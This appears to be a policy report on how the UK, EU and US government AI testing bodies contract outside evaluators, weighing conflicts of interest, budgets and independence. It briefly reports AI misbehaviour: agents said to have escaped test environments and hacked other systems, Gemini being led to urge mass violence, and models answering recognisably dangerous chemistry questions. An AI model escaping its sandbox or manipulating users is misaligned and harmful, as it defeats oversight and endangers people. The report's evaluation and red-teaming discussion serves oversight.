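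AISI would find it hard to avoid contractors that also work for AI developers altogether. The best way to learn how to break a model's safeguards is to practise on the strongest models, and only their developers can offer access before release. Excluding everyone with an industry client would leave AISI with less experienced suppliers and probably worse tests. The public also benefits somewhat when an evaluator uses what it learned from one developer to find a similar fault in another's model, if its confidentiality agreements allow it.

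The danger depends on the task. A supplier that writes biology questions for AISI has little opportunity to favour a client, because AISI's own staff can run the questions on every model and compare the scores. A supplier that chooses which models to examine, or decides whether a weakness is serious, has far more. So AISI could reasonably accept a supplier with industry ties for the first kind of work and reject it for the second. None of the award notices shows whether AISI makes this distinction.

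### Can AISI be reviewed by a firm it pays?

SaferAI's review of AISI has an obvious weakness, since the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which is responsible for AISI, chose SaferAI without competition and could hire it again. The contract's notice also lists DSIT as the body for review procedures, so a rival who objected to the award would have to complain to the department that made it. DSIT published the notice on the day it signed the contract, so outsiders could not comment beforehand.

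Payment alone doesn't make a review worthless. Companies pay their own financial auditors, and people rely on the results because professional rules and legal liability restrain the auditor. SaferAI isn't bound by rules of that kind, but it has other sources of work, including under the European Commission's AI tender, and the fee is hardly large enough to make it dependent on DSIT. An honest reviewer might also welcome the chance to tell AISI what it was doing wrong.

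Whether this is good enough depends on what the review is for. If AISI wants private advice on improving its methods, it has good reason to choose a reviewer it respects and little reason to want flattery, so independence matters less than competence. If DSIT wants to show Parliament or the public that AISI's methods are sound, it would have to let the reviewer set the scope, see any evidence they ask for, and publish the findings without approval. The notice describes the job in a single line and contains no commitment on any of these points.

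The public would get better assurance if an outside body, such as Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, chose the reviewer and received the report while DSIT paid for it. That would take longer, and the watchdog might struggle to judge the candidates in such a specialised field. A simpler step would be for DSIT to promise, before the work starts, to publish the full review and AISI's reply. Without some safeguard of this kind, a favourable review should count as only weak evidence for AISI, although a critical one would be quite convincing.

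### Faculty

Faculty, officially Faculty Science, is a London consultancy that Marc Warner co-founded in 2014. It resells other companies' AI models, notably OpenAI's, and advises governments and businesses on using them, but doesn't build large models itself. It became prominent for analysing data for the Vote Leave campaign before the Brexit referendum. Dominic Cummings, then an adviser to Boris Johnson, gave the firm government work during the pandemic and included Warner in meetings of the government's scientific advisory panel.

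DSIT awarded Faculty its first AI safety contract on 5 September 2023, for the taskforce that became AISI two months later. Find Tender's *AI Safety Research Services* describes the work only as "Link to a unique capability Faculty have". This phrase also serves as the reason for choosing Faculty, but it doesn't identify the capability. The contract cost £487,325 for 60 days, or about £8,100 a day. The second award, in January 2024, was worth more than twice as much and named four research topics. Together, the two contracts make up about half the value of DSIT's direct awards in the table.

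The third contract, for £298,630, raises the most serious questions about conflicts. According to Contracts Finder, AISI wanted an outside team to study a selection of closed-source AI systems and describe their points of attack, the methods an attacker could use and the defences in place. AISI would use the results to model how people might use AI for crime or other harmful purposes. It said the partner would be a "significant strategic collaborator" of its safeguards team and would provide key information about how secure these systems were. Contracts Finder's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) shows that DSIT placed the order through its AI purchasing system.

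#### The objections

In January 2025 the Guardian reported on Faculty's other business (reprinted in full as Rainbow Radio, *British AI startup with government ties is developing tech for military drones*, 2025). A partner company had said Faculty had experience putting AI models onto drones. Another partner, the British start-up Hadean, said the two firms were working on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and exploring the use of autonomous swarms. The Guardian understood that the work with Hadean didn't include weapons targeting. Faculty cited confidentiality agreements and would not say whether it was working on drones that could use lethal force.

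The Guardian also counted at least £26.6 million in government contracts awarded to Faculty, from customers including the National Health Service and the Department for Education. Faculty had sales of £32 million and a loss of £4.4 million in the year to March 2024. The contracts may cover several years, so these figures don't show what share of its income came from the state, but it was clearly a large one. The Guardian disclosed that its owner has invested in a venture fund that holds a minority stake in Faculty.

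Natalie Bennett, a Green member of the House of Lords, objected that one company, Faculty, was taking many government contracts to work on AI while helping AISI to test models. She compared it to a poacher who was also working as a gamekeeper. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, said AISI's suppliers need to avoid organisational conflicts of interest, and that Faculty should explain how it keeps its advice to AISI unbiased and avoids exploiting what it learns there in its other work.

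Faculty's defence business matters to its independence mainly because it gives the firm another large reason to stay on good terms with the government. The drones, which attracted the headline, have little to do with whether Faculty can judge a chatbot fairly, since AISI wasn't assessing the firm's military products in these contracts. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons may not want the government to hire Faculty at all, which is a reasonable ethical position but a separate issue from independence.

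Faculty's connection with OpenAI is more troubling. The Stack (2026) lists OpenAI among Faculty's customers, so Faculty seems to have both sold OpenAI's models and sold its own services to OpenAI. The Guardian found that Faculty had tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, though Faculty wouldn't list the developers whose models it had tested. OpenAI's main products are closed-source systems of the type AISI's survey covered. If they were among the systems selected, Faculty was looking for weaknesses in products it sells, made by one of its own customers.

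This is a case of impaired objectivity, a term from American purchasing rules. Sanchez-Graells's second concern is closer to unequal access to information. A consultancy that knows from government work which safeguards fail could use that knowledge to advise private clients on which model to buy, or to sell repairs to a developer. Either problem could arise without bad faith. For example, Faculty's staff might find it natural to describe a flaw in a familiar product as minor.

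#### The replies

Faculty answered that governments and developers trusted it because it had worked on AI safety for a decade, including on child sexual abuse and terrorism. It also said it had rigorous ethical policies and internal processes, and followed the Ministry of Defence's guidelines on AI. Its experience is a good reason to hire it, but the critics were objecting to its being trusted by both the government and the developers. Its general reference to internal processes also doesn't show whether the people who test OpenAI's models are separate from the people who sell them.

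Faculty's head of defence, Andrew van der Lem, was unconcerned about the story. In *Faculty AI's defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech* (Coulter, 2025), he said that many people had treated it as an advertisement for a British company helping to protect Britain. He had built a defence team of about 70, and staff could opt out of defence work. The interview also covered Faculty's partnership with the French developer Mistral, under which each company would help introduce the other to clients. A firm with two developers as partners has less reason to protect either one, but it now has an interest in how both compare with their rivals.

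The government declined to discuss individual contracts. It had earlier defended using Faculty on the grounds that "crucially, they are not conflicted through the development of their own model". That rules out the most direct conflict, in which Faculty would test its own model, but it doesn't address resale. A company that sells another developer's model also has an interest in that model passing safety tests.

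The government still has a reasonable defence. In 2023 it had few qualified suppliers to choose from, and AISI's own researchers could check much of what Faculty produced. Nobody has published evidence that Faculty softened a finding. DSIT could have reduced the risk cheaply, for example by keeping Faculty away from OpenAI's models or by paying a second firm to repeat a sample of its work. It may have taken steps like these, in which case publishing the terms would have answered most of the criticism.

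Another DSIT order form with Faculty, dated 20 December 2024, appears in Contracts Finder's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024). Officials redacted the order reference and the company's address and registration number, citing the exemption for personal information. They had published the same registration number two months earlier on the safeguards survey form.

#### New owners

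The global consultancy Accenture announced on 6 January 2026 that it was buying Faculty, and completed the purchase on 16 March (Accenture, 2026). Warner became Accenture's chief technology officer while continuing to run Faculty, and more than 400 staff moved to Accenture. None of the awards in the table since November 2024 went to Faculty, but the sale would affect any future bid.

As part of Accenture, a group of about 784,000 people, Faculty depends much less on OpenAI or on any single government contract. But Accenture also has a vast business helping companies adopt AI, and it has its own dealings with developers. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* that Accenture specialists would work inside Anthropic and monitor how it develops its models. If AISI hired Faculty again to examine Anthropic's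 safeguards, one part of Accenture would be checking a company that another part was already monitoring. A serious flaw found by Faculty might embarrass the Accenture team inside Anthropic. DSIT would therefore need to ask about the whole group's clients, since it would learn very little from the old assurance that Faculty builds no model of its own.

### Company money in the Alignment Project

AISI runs the Alignment Project, which gives grants for research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In its first round it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in sums of £50,000 to £1 million. Its funders include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, along with charities and public bodies such as ARIA.

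AISI tests products from some of the companies that fund the grants. It published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards. The grants go to outside researchers, so the companies aren't paying for AISI's evaluations or salaries. The programme has many funders, so one company's withdrawal wouldn't necessarily end it. Pooling the money also lets researchers receive industry funding without negotiating directly with a developer.

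But the grants add to AISI's dependence on the companies. A developer that disliked a test result could already refuse to share its next model, and it could now also decline to fund the next round of grants. Officials would be aware of both risks even if no company made a threat. The project's page names the funders but not how much each contributed, which makes it hard to judge how much AISI would lose if one withdrew. Publishing those sums would help, as would keeping the staff who raise money from companies apart from the staff who decide how to report on their models. The larger weakness is that AISI has no legal right to test models. With that right, it could keep testing a company's models even if the company stopped funding the grants.

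## The European Commission's tender for AI risk evaluations

The European Commission's AI Office has legal powers that AISI lacks. It can test a company's AI model without relying on the company's voluntary cooperation, and the Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules. In May 2025 the Commission opened a tender worth about €9 million for outside help with this work. Conflicts of interest matter more here than in AISI's contracts, because a company facing a fine will scrutinize the evidence, including who wrote the test and who else pays them.

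### Why the AI Office hired outsiders

National authorities enforce most of the EU AI Act, but only the Commission enforces its rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Developers of models classed as posing "systemic risks", for instance to public security or democratic processes, must evaluate the models and assess those risks. Without tests of its own, the Commission's AI Office would struggle to tell from the developers' results whether they had looked hard enough for dangers.

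In the tender notice, the European Commission based the work on three articles of the AI Act. Article 89 lets the AI Office monitor compliance, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to obey the rules, reduce a risk or restrict access to the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the OECD.

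The AI Office has few people for all this. Forkast put its staff at over 125 across six units, and their duties also include technical standards and codes of practice. National regulators are unlikely to have experts to lend. The Future of Life Institute reports that Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the Act, said member states are losing technical experts to better-paying technology companies.

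The AI Office recruits slowly and from a narrow field. In 2026 it invited applications for about 40 enforcement posts in 2027, if the EU budget allows for them. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), candidates must be EU citizens, know two EU languages and pass an EU selection test, and their first contract lasts one year. The citizenship rule alone excludes most people at the American and British organisations that do much of the leading work on evaluations, but the AI Office can hire those organisations as contractors.

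The new technology specialists would build evaluation tools and run tests, which is largely what the contractors do now. So the contractors may be filling in until the AI Office has a bigger team of its own. At least two of the contracts last about three years from early 2026, so contractors and new staff would overlap for up to two years.

### The six lots

The Commission divided the tender into six lots and let organisations bid for any of them separately. The advertised values add up to €9,080,000.

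| Lot | Advertised value | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1,800,000 | FAR.AI, with SecureBio and SaferAI |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2,000,000 | Unclear |
| 3. Loss of control | €1,800,000 | Unclear |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1,200,000 | Lead unclear; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | €1,200,000 | Technopolis Group, with partners |
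| 6. Software for testing AI agents | €1,080,000 | Unclear |

The lead contractor is therefore clear for only a third of the money. This is worse than in the UK, where DSIT's notices are hard to find but name the main supplier.

Contractors on the five risk lots have similar tasks. In biology, for example, the contractor and officials might hold workshops and agree on a scenario, such as a person with little training using a chatbot to grow a dangerous virus. They would then set a threshold, perhaps the point at which a model can solve laboratory problems as well as an expert. The contractor would write new tests of that ability, which would stay private to the Commission, and fit existing public tests into the same framework. It would also write a standard procedure and a report template so that officials can compare models.

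The Commission can order further work as needed. This includes red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or get past its safeguards, and human uplift studies like those AISI planned. Contractors also brief officials regularly on new models, incidents and methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities. The sixth lot covers software, cloud support and methods for testing agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

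MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported the opening of the tender on 2 May 2025. Technopolis held its first project meeting about eight months later, in January 2026. DSIT hired Mila much faster, but without a competition. AI changes a lot in eight months, so a contractor who had promised a fixed set of tests in spring 2025 might have delivered obsolete ones. The on-demand work and regular briefings give the Commission some protection against that.

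#### Who could bid, and on what terms

Companies, non-profits and universities could all bid. The money comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*. Under the European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025–2027* (2026), all bidders submit a security self-assessment, and on some topics the Commission can restrict or exclude organisations controlled from outside the EU. It is concerned that a foreign government could use its own laws to make a supplier hand over sensitive European data.

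That concern applies fairly directly to a set of private tests for weapons knowledge. FAR.AI and SecureBio are both American, so the Commission evidently didn't exclude American organisations from the CBRN lot altogether. It may have attached conditions, or the two organisations may have bid through European entities.

The terms on conflicts of interest probably follow the department's usual pattern. Another of the European Commission's 2025 tenders, for two chatbots that explain EU digital laws, included a declaration on conflicts of interest and on "professional conflicting interests", meaning other business that could affect how a supplier does the job. Such a declaration is useful if officials check it and act on it, and it would be more useful if the public could read it, since rivals and journalists often know about clients that officials don't.

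SecureBio (2026) is supplying ready-made evaluations, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and custom ones to fill gaps. Developers may already know the ready-made tests, so a high score could partly reflect practice. The custom tests are the ones worth keeping secret, but SecureBio's staff will remember their contents when they work for someone else.

### The CBRN consortium and its budget

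FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit founded in 2022, leads the consortium for three years. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes each organisation's role. SecureBio assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, the Paris organisation that also reviewed AISI's methods, works on governance and risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI, a British research centre, for threat modelling; Nemesys Insights for weapons expertise; and Equistamp for engineering the tests.

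If the contract is worth the advertised €1.8 million, the six organisations share €600,000 a year, or €100,000 each if they split it equally. The real shares surely differ, because a lead partner does more than a subcontractor. The total may also be lower, since the winning bid may have been below the advertised value.

A machine-learning or biosecurity specialist might cost an employer €150,000 a year, including taxes, office space and computing. On that assumption, the lot pays for four people, or two-thirds of a person at each organisation. The organisations must run workshops, build tests, attack new models and brief officials on four kinds of weapon. SecureBio also plans to measure how well human experts do on the tests, which will be expensive because of the experts' time. For comparison, €100,000 would have paid for about eleven days of Faculty's first contract with the British government.

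The whole tender is small by the same measure. If all six lots last three years, it provides about €3 million a year, enough for 20 people at €150,000 each, which is half the number the AI Office hopes to hire in 2027. AISI's known contracts total £18.2 million (about €21 million), more than twice the value of the EU tender, even though AISI cannot compel anyone to act and the AI Office can impose fines.

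The Commission could have funded the tender more generously. The tender takes less than 0.3% of the Digital Europe Programme's €3.2 billion for 2025–2027. The same programme has an indicative €15 million for a shared data platform on cultural heritage, which may be a good project but is hardly more urgent than checking whether AI models help people make weapons.

SecureBio's existing tests make the low budget more plausible, because adapting a test costs much less than writing a new one. Some of the engineering done for one government will also be useful to the next. But to stay within the budget, contractors may use tests they already have, whether or not those tests suit the scenario the workshop chose.

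### Are donors subsidising enforcement?

Donors have paid for part of this work. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations from entrepreneurs, gave FAR.AI $500,000 for tests of whether models manipulate people. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the grant as funding the evaluations that FAR.AI is developing for the AI Office's consortium on manipulation. The charity gave another $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month project on manipulation evaluations, also for the AI Office.

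At $1.17 to the euro, FAR.AI's grant is worth about €430,000. That is more than a third of the manipulation lot's advertised value and slightly more than the lot provides in a year. FAR.AI is only a subcontractor on the lot, so the grant probably exceeds its fee. The FAR.AI and Apart Research grants together equal about half of the lot's value.

Founders Pledge justified the grants by arguing that the AI Office had a mandate to enforce standards on manipulation but lacked the capacity, and that non-profits needed money before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. A three-year contract might have produced good tests by 2028, but Founders Pledge wanted them ready when the Commission could first use them.

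This is still a subsidy, because the AI Office gets more work, or gets it sooner, than its own budget would buy. The case for accepting it is strong in the short run, because the alternative in 2026 was probably weaker tests, and money from a charity raises fewer worries than money from the developers whose models the AI Office is testing. FAR.AI had also shown that it could do the job. It found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused when asked for the same thing directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

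The subsidy could do harm in the long run. A donor-funded supplier can offer a price that others can't match, and officials may come to believe that evaluations cost that little. When the donor's priorities change, the regulator would have neither the tests nor a budget for them.

Donors also influence which parts of the law the Commission can enforce well. Founders Pledge chose manipulation partly because it considered the risk neglected, noting that Google was the only major developer to track it in its published safety framework. That is a sensible reason for a charity to spend money. But the sociotechnical lot, which covers matters such as discrimination, has the same advertised value. If no donor tops it up, the Commission may be better prepared to act on manipulation even though no legislator chose to prioritize it.

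Founders Pledge also gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and media work to defend the UK's AI safety institutions. In a dispute over a fine, a developer's lawyers could say that the donor behind the evidence also pays for campaigns in favour of AI oversight. That would not invalidate a sound test, since anyone can repeat it, but the Commission would be in a stronger position if it had paid for the test itself.

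The programme's ban on double funding doesn't deal with the problem, because it stops the EU budget from paying twice for the same costs but doesn't cover money from private donors. The Commission could ask contractors to declare any outside funding for the same work and publish the amounts. It would also learn what the work really costs, which would help it set the next budget.

### Why AI safety groups were missing from EU tenders

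In 2025 a consultant who helps organisations bid for EU contracts argued that AI safety groups were passing up a large opportunity. He said that new AI tenders worth millions kept going to the same consultancies because the people with the expertise never applied. In his view, these consultancies knew the paperwork thoroughly but mostly didn't understand the risks. His example was the €9 million tender, and he offered to help groups with their bids for free.

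The consultant's rules of thumb suggest that small organisations face high barriers. An organisation with fewer than 15 staff needs a partner, one with 15 to 50 might manage alone, and one with more than 50 staff and three years of history can comfortably bid by itself. Bidders also need at least one substantial earlier project to cite, which is hard for a new group that has only done uncommissioned research. The consultant had a commercial interest in finding new bidders, but these problems are common in public procurement and he had little reason to invent them.

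The results partly support his view. AI safety groups won the CBRN lot once they combined, with six organisations covering skills that none of them had alone. But they must coordinate six employers on a budget that covers about four people.

The sociotechnical lot went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy of the kind he had complained about. In *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026), Technopolis announced that it would work until the end of 2028 with TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and with Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford. It seems to have met his objection by bringing in these specialists. A consultancy that handles the administration and leaves the science to its partners may even suit researchers who dislike paperwork, if enough of the fee reaches them.

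### Suppliers with several roles

#### Working for several governments

SecureBio described the EU award as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the American testing centre, then called CAISI. SaferAI has worked for AISI. This kind of overlap is hard to avoid with so few qualified suppliers. But governments can compare results more easily if the same people designed the tests, and suppliers can avoid repeating mistakes they made in another country.

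The drawback is that the governments' conclusions are less independent than they look. If the US government and the European Commission both found that a new model gives little help with viruses, their agreement would normally be reassuring. But if SecureBio wrote both sets of questions and overlooked the same step in the process, both tests would have the same gap. The governments could guard against this by having a different team write part of each test.

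SecureBio's clients could also end up on opposite sides of a dispute. The Trump administration has threatened tariffs against countries that fine American technology companies, and the US mission to the EU reportedly pressured the Commission over its code of practice for general-purpose models. If a SecureBio test contributed to a fine on an American developer, SecureBio would have helped one client do something that another client's government strongly opposes. There is no sign that this has influenced SecureBio's work, but it is a reason for the Commission to avoid depending on one supplier for the most contentious findings.

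#### Helping to shape the rules

Technopolis helped the AI Office prepare that code of practice, which sets out how developers can show that they comply with the Act. It is now designing a compliance toolkit and tests for the same office. The experience should help, but a firm that helped produce the code may be slow to notice what it leaves out. This is a more realistic worry than Technopolis having written rules to suit itself. It had little opportunity to do so, because about 1,000 participants took part in developing the code under thirteen appointed experts.

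FAR.AI is active in American policy. In 2025 it organised a conference in Washington with three think tanks. The proposals there included New York's RAISE Act, a bill requiring safety plans and third-party audits from leading AI companies. Mark Beall, co-founder of Gladstone AI, gave a keynote speech. FAR.AI stands to gain if such audits become compulsory and should disclose this when it advises officials on them, though hosting a debate is very different from lobbying for a particular bill.

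The AI Office has asked evaluators to help set the standards for evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified an outside organisation must be when a developer hires it to test a model. Applicants needed a record of high-quality evaluations or of influential writing on the subject. Officials could hardly draft workable standards without such people, but an established evaluator has an interest in standards that it already meets and newcomers don't. This conflict of interest resembles the problem of biased ground rules in American purchasing law.

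The workshop did not cover the independent experts whom the Commission can appoint under Article 92 to evaluate models on its behalf. It is therefore unclear whether they will have to meet the standard the Commission is developing for experts hired by developers. A lower standard for the Commission's experts would be odd, since their findings can lead to a fine.

#### Working with developers

An organisation could plausibly test a model for its developer one year and for the AI Office the next. It would then be checking its own earlier work, and would look foolish if it found a serious problem the second time. Banning evaluators from having any industry clients would go too far, as it would for AISI, but barring them from examining the same model for both its developer and the AI Office would deal with the worst cases with little downside.

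FAR.AI's dealings with Google were healthier because it found a fault and the company responded. Under the EU contract, FAR.AI might not be free to publish a similar finding, since the Commission would own the tests and probably the results. But the Commission could order the developer to fix the fault, whereas FAR.AI had to rely on Google to do so voluntarily.

### From a test to a fine

Contractors advise the Commission, which decides how to act. If a model crosses one of the thresholds, officials can demand documents, order further tests and require the developer to reduce the risk. They can also fine a developer that has broken the rules. A high score on a dangerous ability does not by itself break them, so the Commission would need to show that the developer had failed in a duty, for example by assessing the risk badly or leaving it unaddressed.

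The Commission may soon open its first big cases. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. These incidents fall under cyber offence and loss of control, the subjects of two of the tender's lots, which are worth €3.8 million together. It is unclear who won either lot, and nobody has publicly linked any of the tender's contractors to the cases.

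Tests would probably be secondary in such an investigation, because officials need the companies' logs, internal messages and staff to find out what happened. A contractor could help them interpret the logs, or test whether the same model would escape again under similar conditions. Contractors can't settle the main legal dispute, which is whether the Act's exemption for research covers this kind of testing. Some lawyers argue that it does, in which case the quality of the evidence would hardly matter.

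If the Commission relies on a contractor's private test to justify a fine, the developer will ask to see the test. The developer has a fair claim to examine the evidence against it, but once its engineers have read the questions, the test is of little use for evaluating its next model. The Commission could keep a reserve of tests and use up one set per case, but with four people per lot, contractors may struggle to write replacements fast enough.

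## The US centre for AI testing and its evaluation contracts

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, buys the same kinds of tests as AISI and the European Commission, but it has a much smaller budget than AISI, and no law sets out its duties. It is part of NIST, the US standards agency, which signs its contracts. In 2026 the centre lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish, so its suppliers now have to consider these problems as well as their own chances of winning work.

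### Five suppliers under one ceiling

NIST advertised the chemistry and biology work in spring 2025, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute, and chose the suppliers in August, after the Commerce Secretary had renamed the centre. Organisations of any size could bid, but bidding was risky. NIST amended the tender four times and changed the description of the work. It had also not yet obtained the approvals it needed under President Trump's cost-cutting programme, according to the notice in Loren Data's *SAM Daily* (2025), and it warned that it could cancel the tender without covering anyone's costs. Large consultancies expect to write off some bids, but a non-profit may have to pay for a failed one out of donations.

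The five winners included Battelle, a research institute in Ohio; Deloitte, which had already won AISI's contract for chemistry and biology benchmarks; and Frontier Design Group, based in Virginia. The fourth, Signature Science, is a Texas consultancy owned by the Southwest Research Institute. It offered human uplift studies in a laboratory and red-teaming by experts on chemical and biological threats. It also does red-teaming with AI developers, so it could end up testing the same model for its maker and for the government. The fifth, SecureBio, is the biosecurity non-profit that later joined the European consortium, and it is the closest of the five to an AI safety organisation.

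The agreement guaranteed none of the five suppliers any income. According to Federal Compass, agencies use this type of agreement when they don't yet know what they will need, how much of it or at what price. Spread evenly over five suppliers and five years, $3 million comes to $120,000 per supplier per year, which might not pay for one specialist. Public records can make the sum look bigger than it is, because the entries for Battelle and SecureBio each show the full $3 million. Adding up five such entries would give $15 million.

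SecureBio's $331,800 came from a single order dated 17 October 2025, and a later profile, Sweetspot's *SECUREBIO INC*, still lists that order as its only federal income. The money would employ about two specialists for a year. SecureBio would so far have received little more than half of what it expected if it had budgeted for an equal share of the ceiling, $600,000, and about a ninth if it had hired staff based on the headline figure. The agreement's first year ended on 17 August 2026, so any further order depends on NIST having exercised the first of the agreement's four options.

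### The cybersecurity order

NIST committed more money to tests of hacking ability, and it bought them in a way that excluded non-profits. HigherGov's *Development of Evaluation Tasks for Assessing Cybersecurity Capabilities of Frontier Models* describes a one-year order from Analygence, a cybersecurity company in Maryland, starting on 1 September 2025 and worth up to $2,095,338. About three months in, NIST had committed $813,700, or 39% of the maximum. NIST pays by the hour, and HigherGov estimates that the work occupies 13 full-time people, which would be about $161,000 per person at the order's full value.

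NIST placed the order through a list of pre-approved suppliers it had set up for cybersecurity and privacy support, an arrangement that Edwards (2024) values at up to $125 million over five years. It reserved the AI order for small businesses on the list, and two bid. NIST had already given Analygence a $1.75 million order for cybersecurity analysis and email support (NIST, 2024), and the company also helped to process entries for the National Vulnerability Database, the agency's public catalogue of software flaws. That experience is useful for hacking tests, which often start from a known flaw, but working out what it means when a model passes or fails is a different skill.

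US rules count only for-profit firms as small businesses, so a non-profit with ten staff cannot win an order like this one, even though a company several times its size can. A for-profit AI evaluator that had missed its chance to join the list could not have won it either. AISI's contract for cyber and autonomy tests attracted 18 bids two months earlier, so NIST probably gave up a good deal of choice by limiting this order to small businesses on the list.

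Buying this way makes some sense. An existing list is quick to use, and NIST could place the order before the government's financial year ended on 30 September. Congress also wants agencies to buy from small firms. A specialist non-profit could still take part as a subcontractor, but HigherGov lists no subcontracts on the order, and a subcontractor would depend on the main supplier for contact with the centre. A non-profit that sells to governments partly to influence how officials think about AI risk would lose much of that benefit if another company attended the meetings instead.

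Early in 2026, NIST looked for companies to run open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) for the centre's tests. Hansen reported in MeriTalk that NIST was considering another small-business competition for this work. Non-profits would lose less this time, because few of them could offer large-scale computing anyway.

### Scale AI's chemistry benchmark

The centre got one of its chemistry tests without a purchase contract. In February 2025 it signed a cooperative research agreement with Scale AI, a San Francisco company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers and governments. The first result was DualChem, which Scale released on 28 October 2026. It has 600 questions about ordinary laboratory work, such as synthesis and purification, whose answers could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon.

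*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that Scale tested more than 30 models on the questions. The models answered about half correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and 48% with a model's help. The models often recognised that a question could be dangerous and answered it anyway. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Sehwag said she had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but had found no such relationship. This finding is more useful than the accuracy scores because it suggests that developers can't fix the problem merely by teaching models to spot dangerous questions.

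The government chose chemistry as the subject, and its experts helped decide the scope and question categories. Chemists working with Scale wrote the questions.

The US government almost certainly paid Scale nothing under this agreement. Federal law lets a government laboratory contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such joint research, but bars it from giving money to the outside partner. The partner may pay the laboratory, though neither Scale nor FedScoop mentions a payment in either direction.

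Scale AI still gained something of commercial value from the agreement. When it announced the deal, it said developers could test their models with Scale and then choose whether to share the results with the government. The centre was in effect lending its reputation to a service that Scale could sell. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, also told FedScoop that the company could easily repeat the exercise in any other field that agencies cared about. If the centre later pays for such tests, Scale will have helped to define what a good test looks like, which is close to the problem of biased ground rules.

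Scale's objectivity is also a concern, because it has an interest in how particular models score. AI developers are among its customers, and Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49% of the company in June 2025. Like AISI, the centre can limit the risk of bias by running the questions itself.

The arrangement also affects the centre's paid suppliers. NIST could have ordered work like DualChem from SecureBio or Signature Science, but Scale could afford to develop it without a fee because it earns money elsewhere. The centre's budget is so small that it would be foolish to refuse free tests. But if officials get used to them, specialist non-profits will find it harder to charge for theirs, just as donor subsidies could distort prices in Europe. Charities can use the same type of agreement, and NIST has signed one for the centre with the non-profit OpenMined, but they would need donors to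 pay for the work.

### Budget, directors and access to models

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Even on the higher figure, AISI has almost six times as much. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety work.)

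The centre's contracts are small in absolute terms but large for an agency of its size. The Analygence order at its full value, plus a fifth of the chemistry and biology ceiling, would come to $2.7 million in a year, more than a quarter of the centre's yearly allocation. The centre could hardly spend much more on contracts without cutting its own staff or getting more money.

Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July, according to Khanna's (2026) letter to the Commerce Secretary. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then became acting director, and the centre still had no permanent director in early November.

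A new director or a new name for the centre doesn't cancel an existing order. But under an ordering agreement NIST can stop placing orders, and a director with different priorities might do so without having to explain the decision to the supplier. Burns's removal suggests that a supplier might also lose work because it has links to a developer this administration disfavours, however fair its tests were. Officials usually worry that links to a developer will make an evaluator too lenient.

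Contractors also depend on the centre's access to models, which developers grant voluntarily. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reported in May 2026 that the centre could examine models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and had completed more than 40 evaluations. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the details of the agreements from its website without explanation. The centre kept testing models, so the agreements may well have survived, but contractors could no longer use the website to check which models their tests were likely to be used on.

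### What the centre stopped publishing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered several agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret networks, has a leading role. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal then reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the agencies carried out the order. In November the Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

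NIST (2026) released the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 17 July. That month the centre and AISI also published joint findings on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and an assessment of GLM-5.3 followed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released on 24 November, invites public comments on how to run uplift studies.

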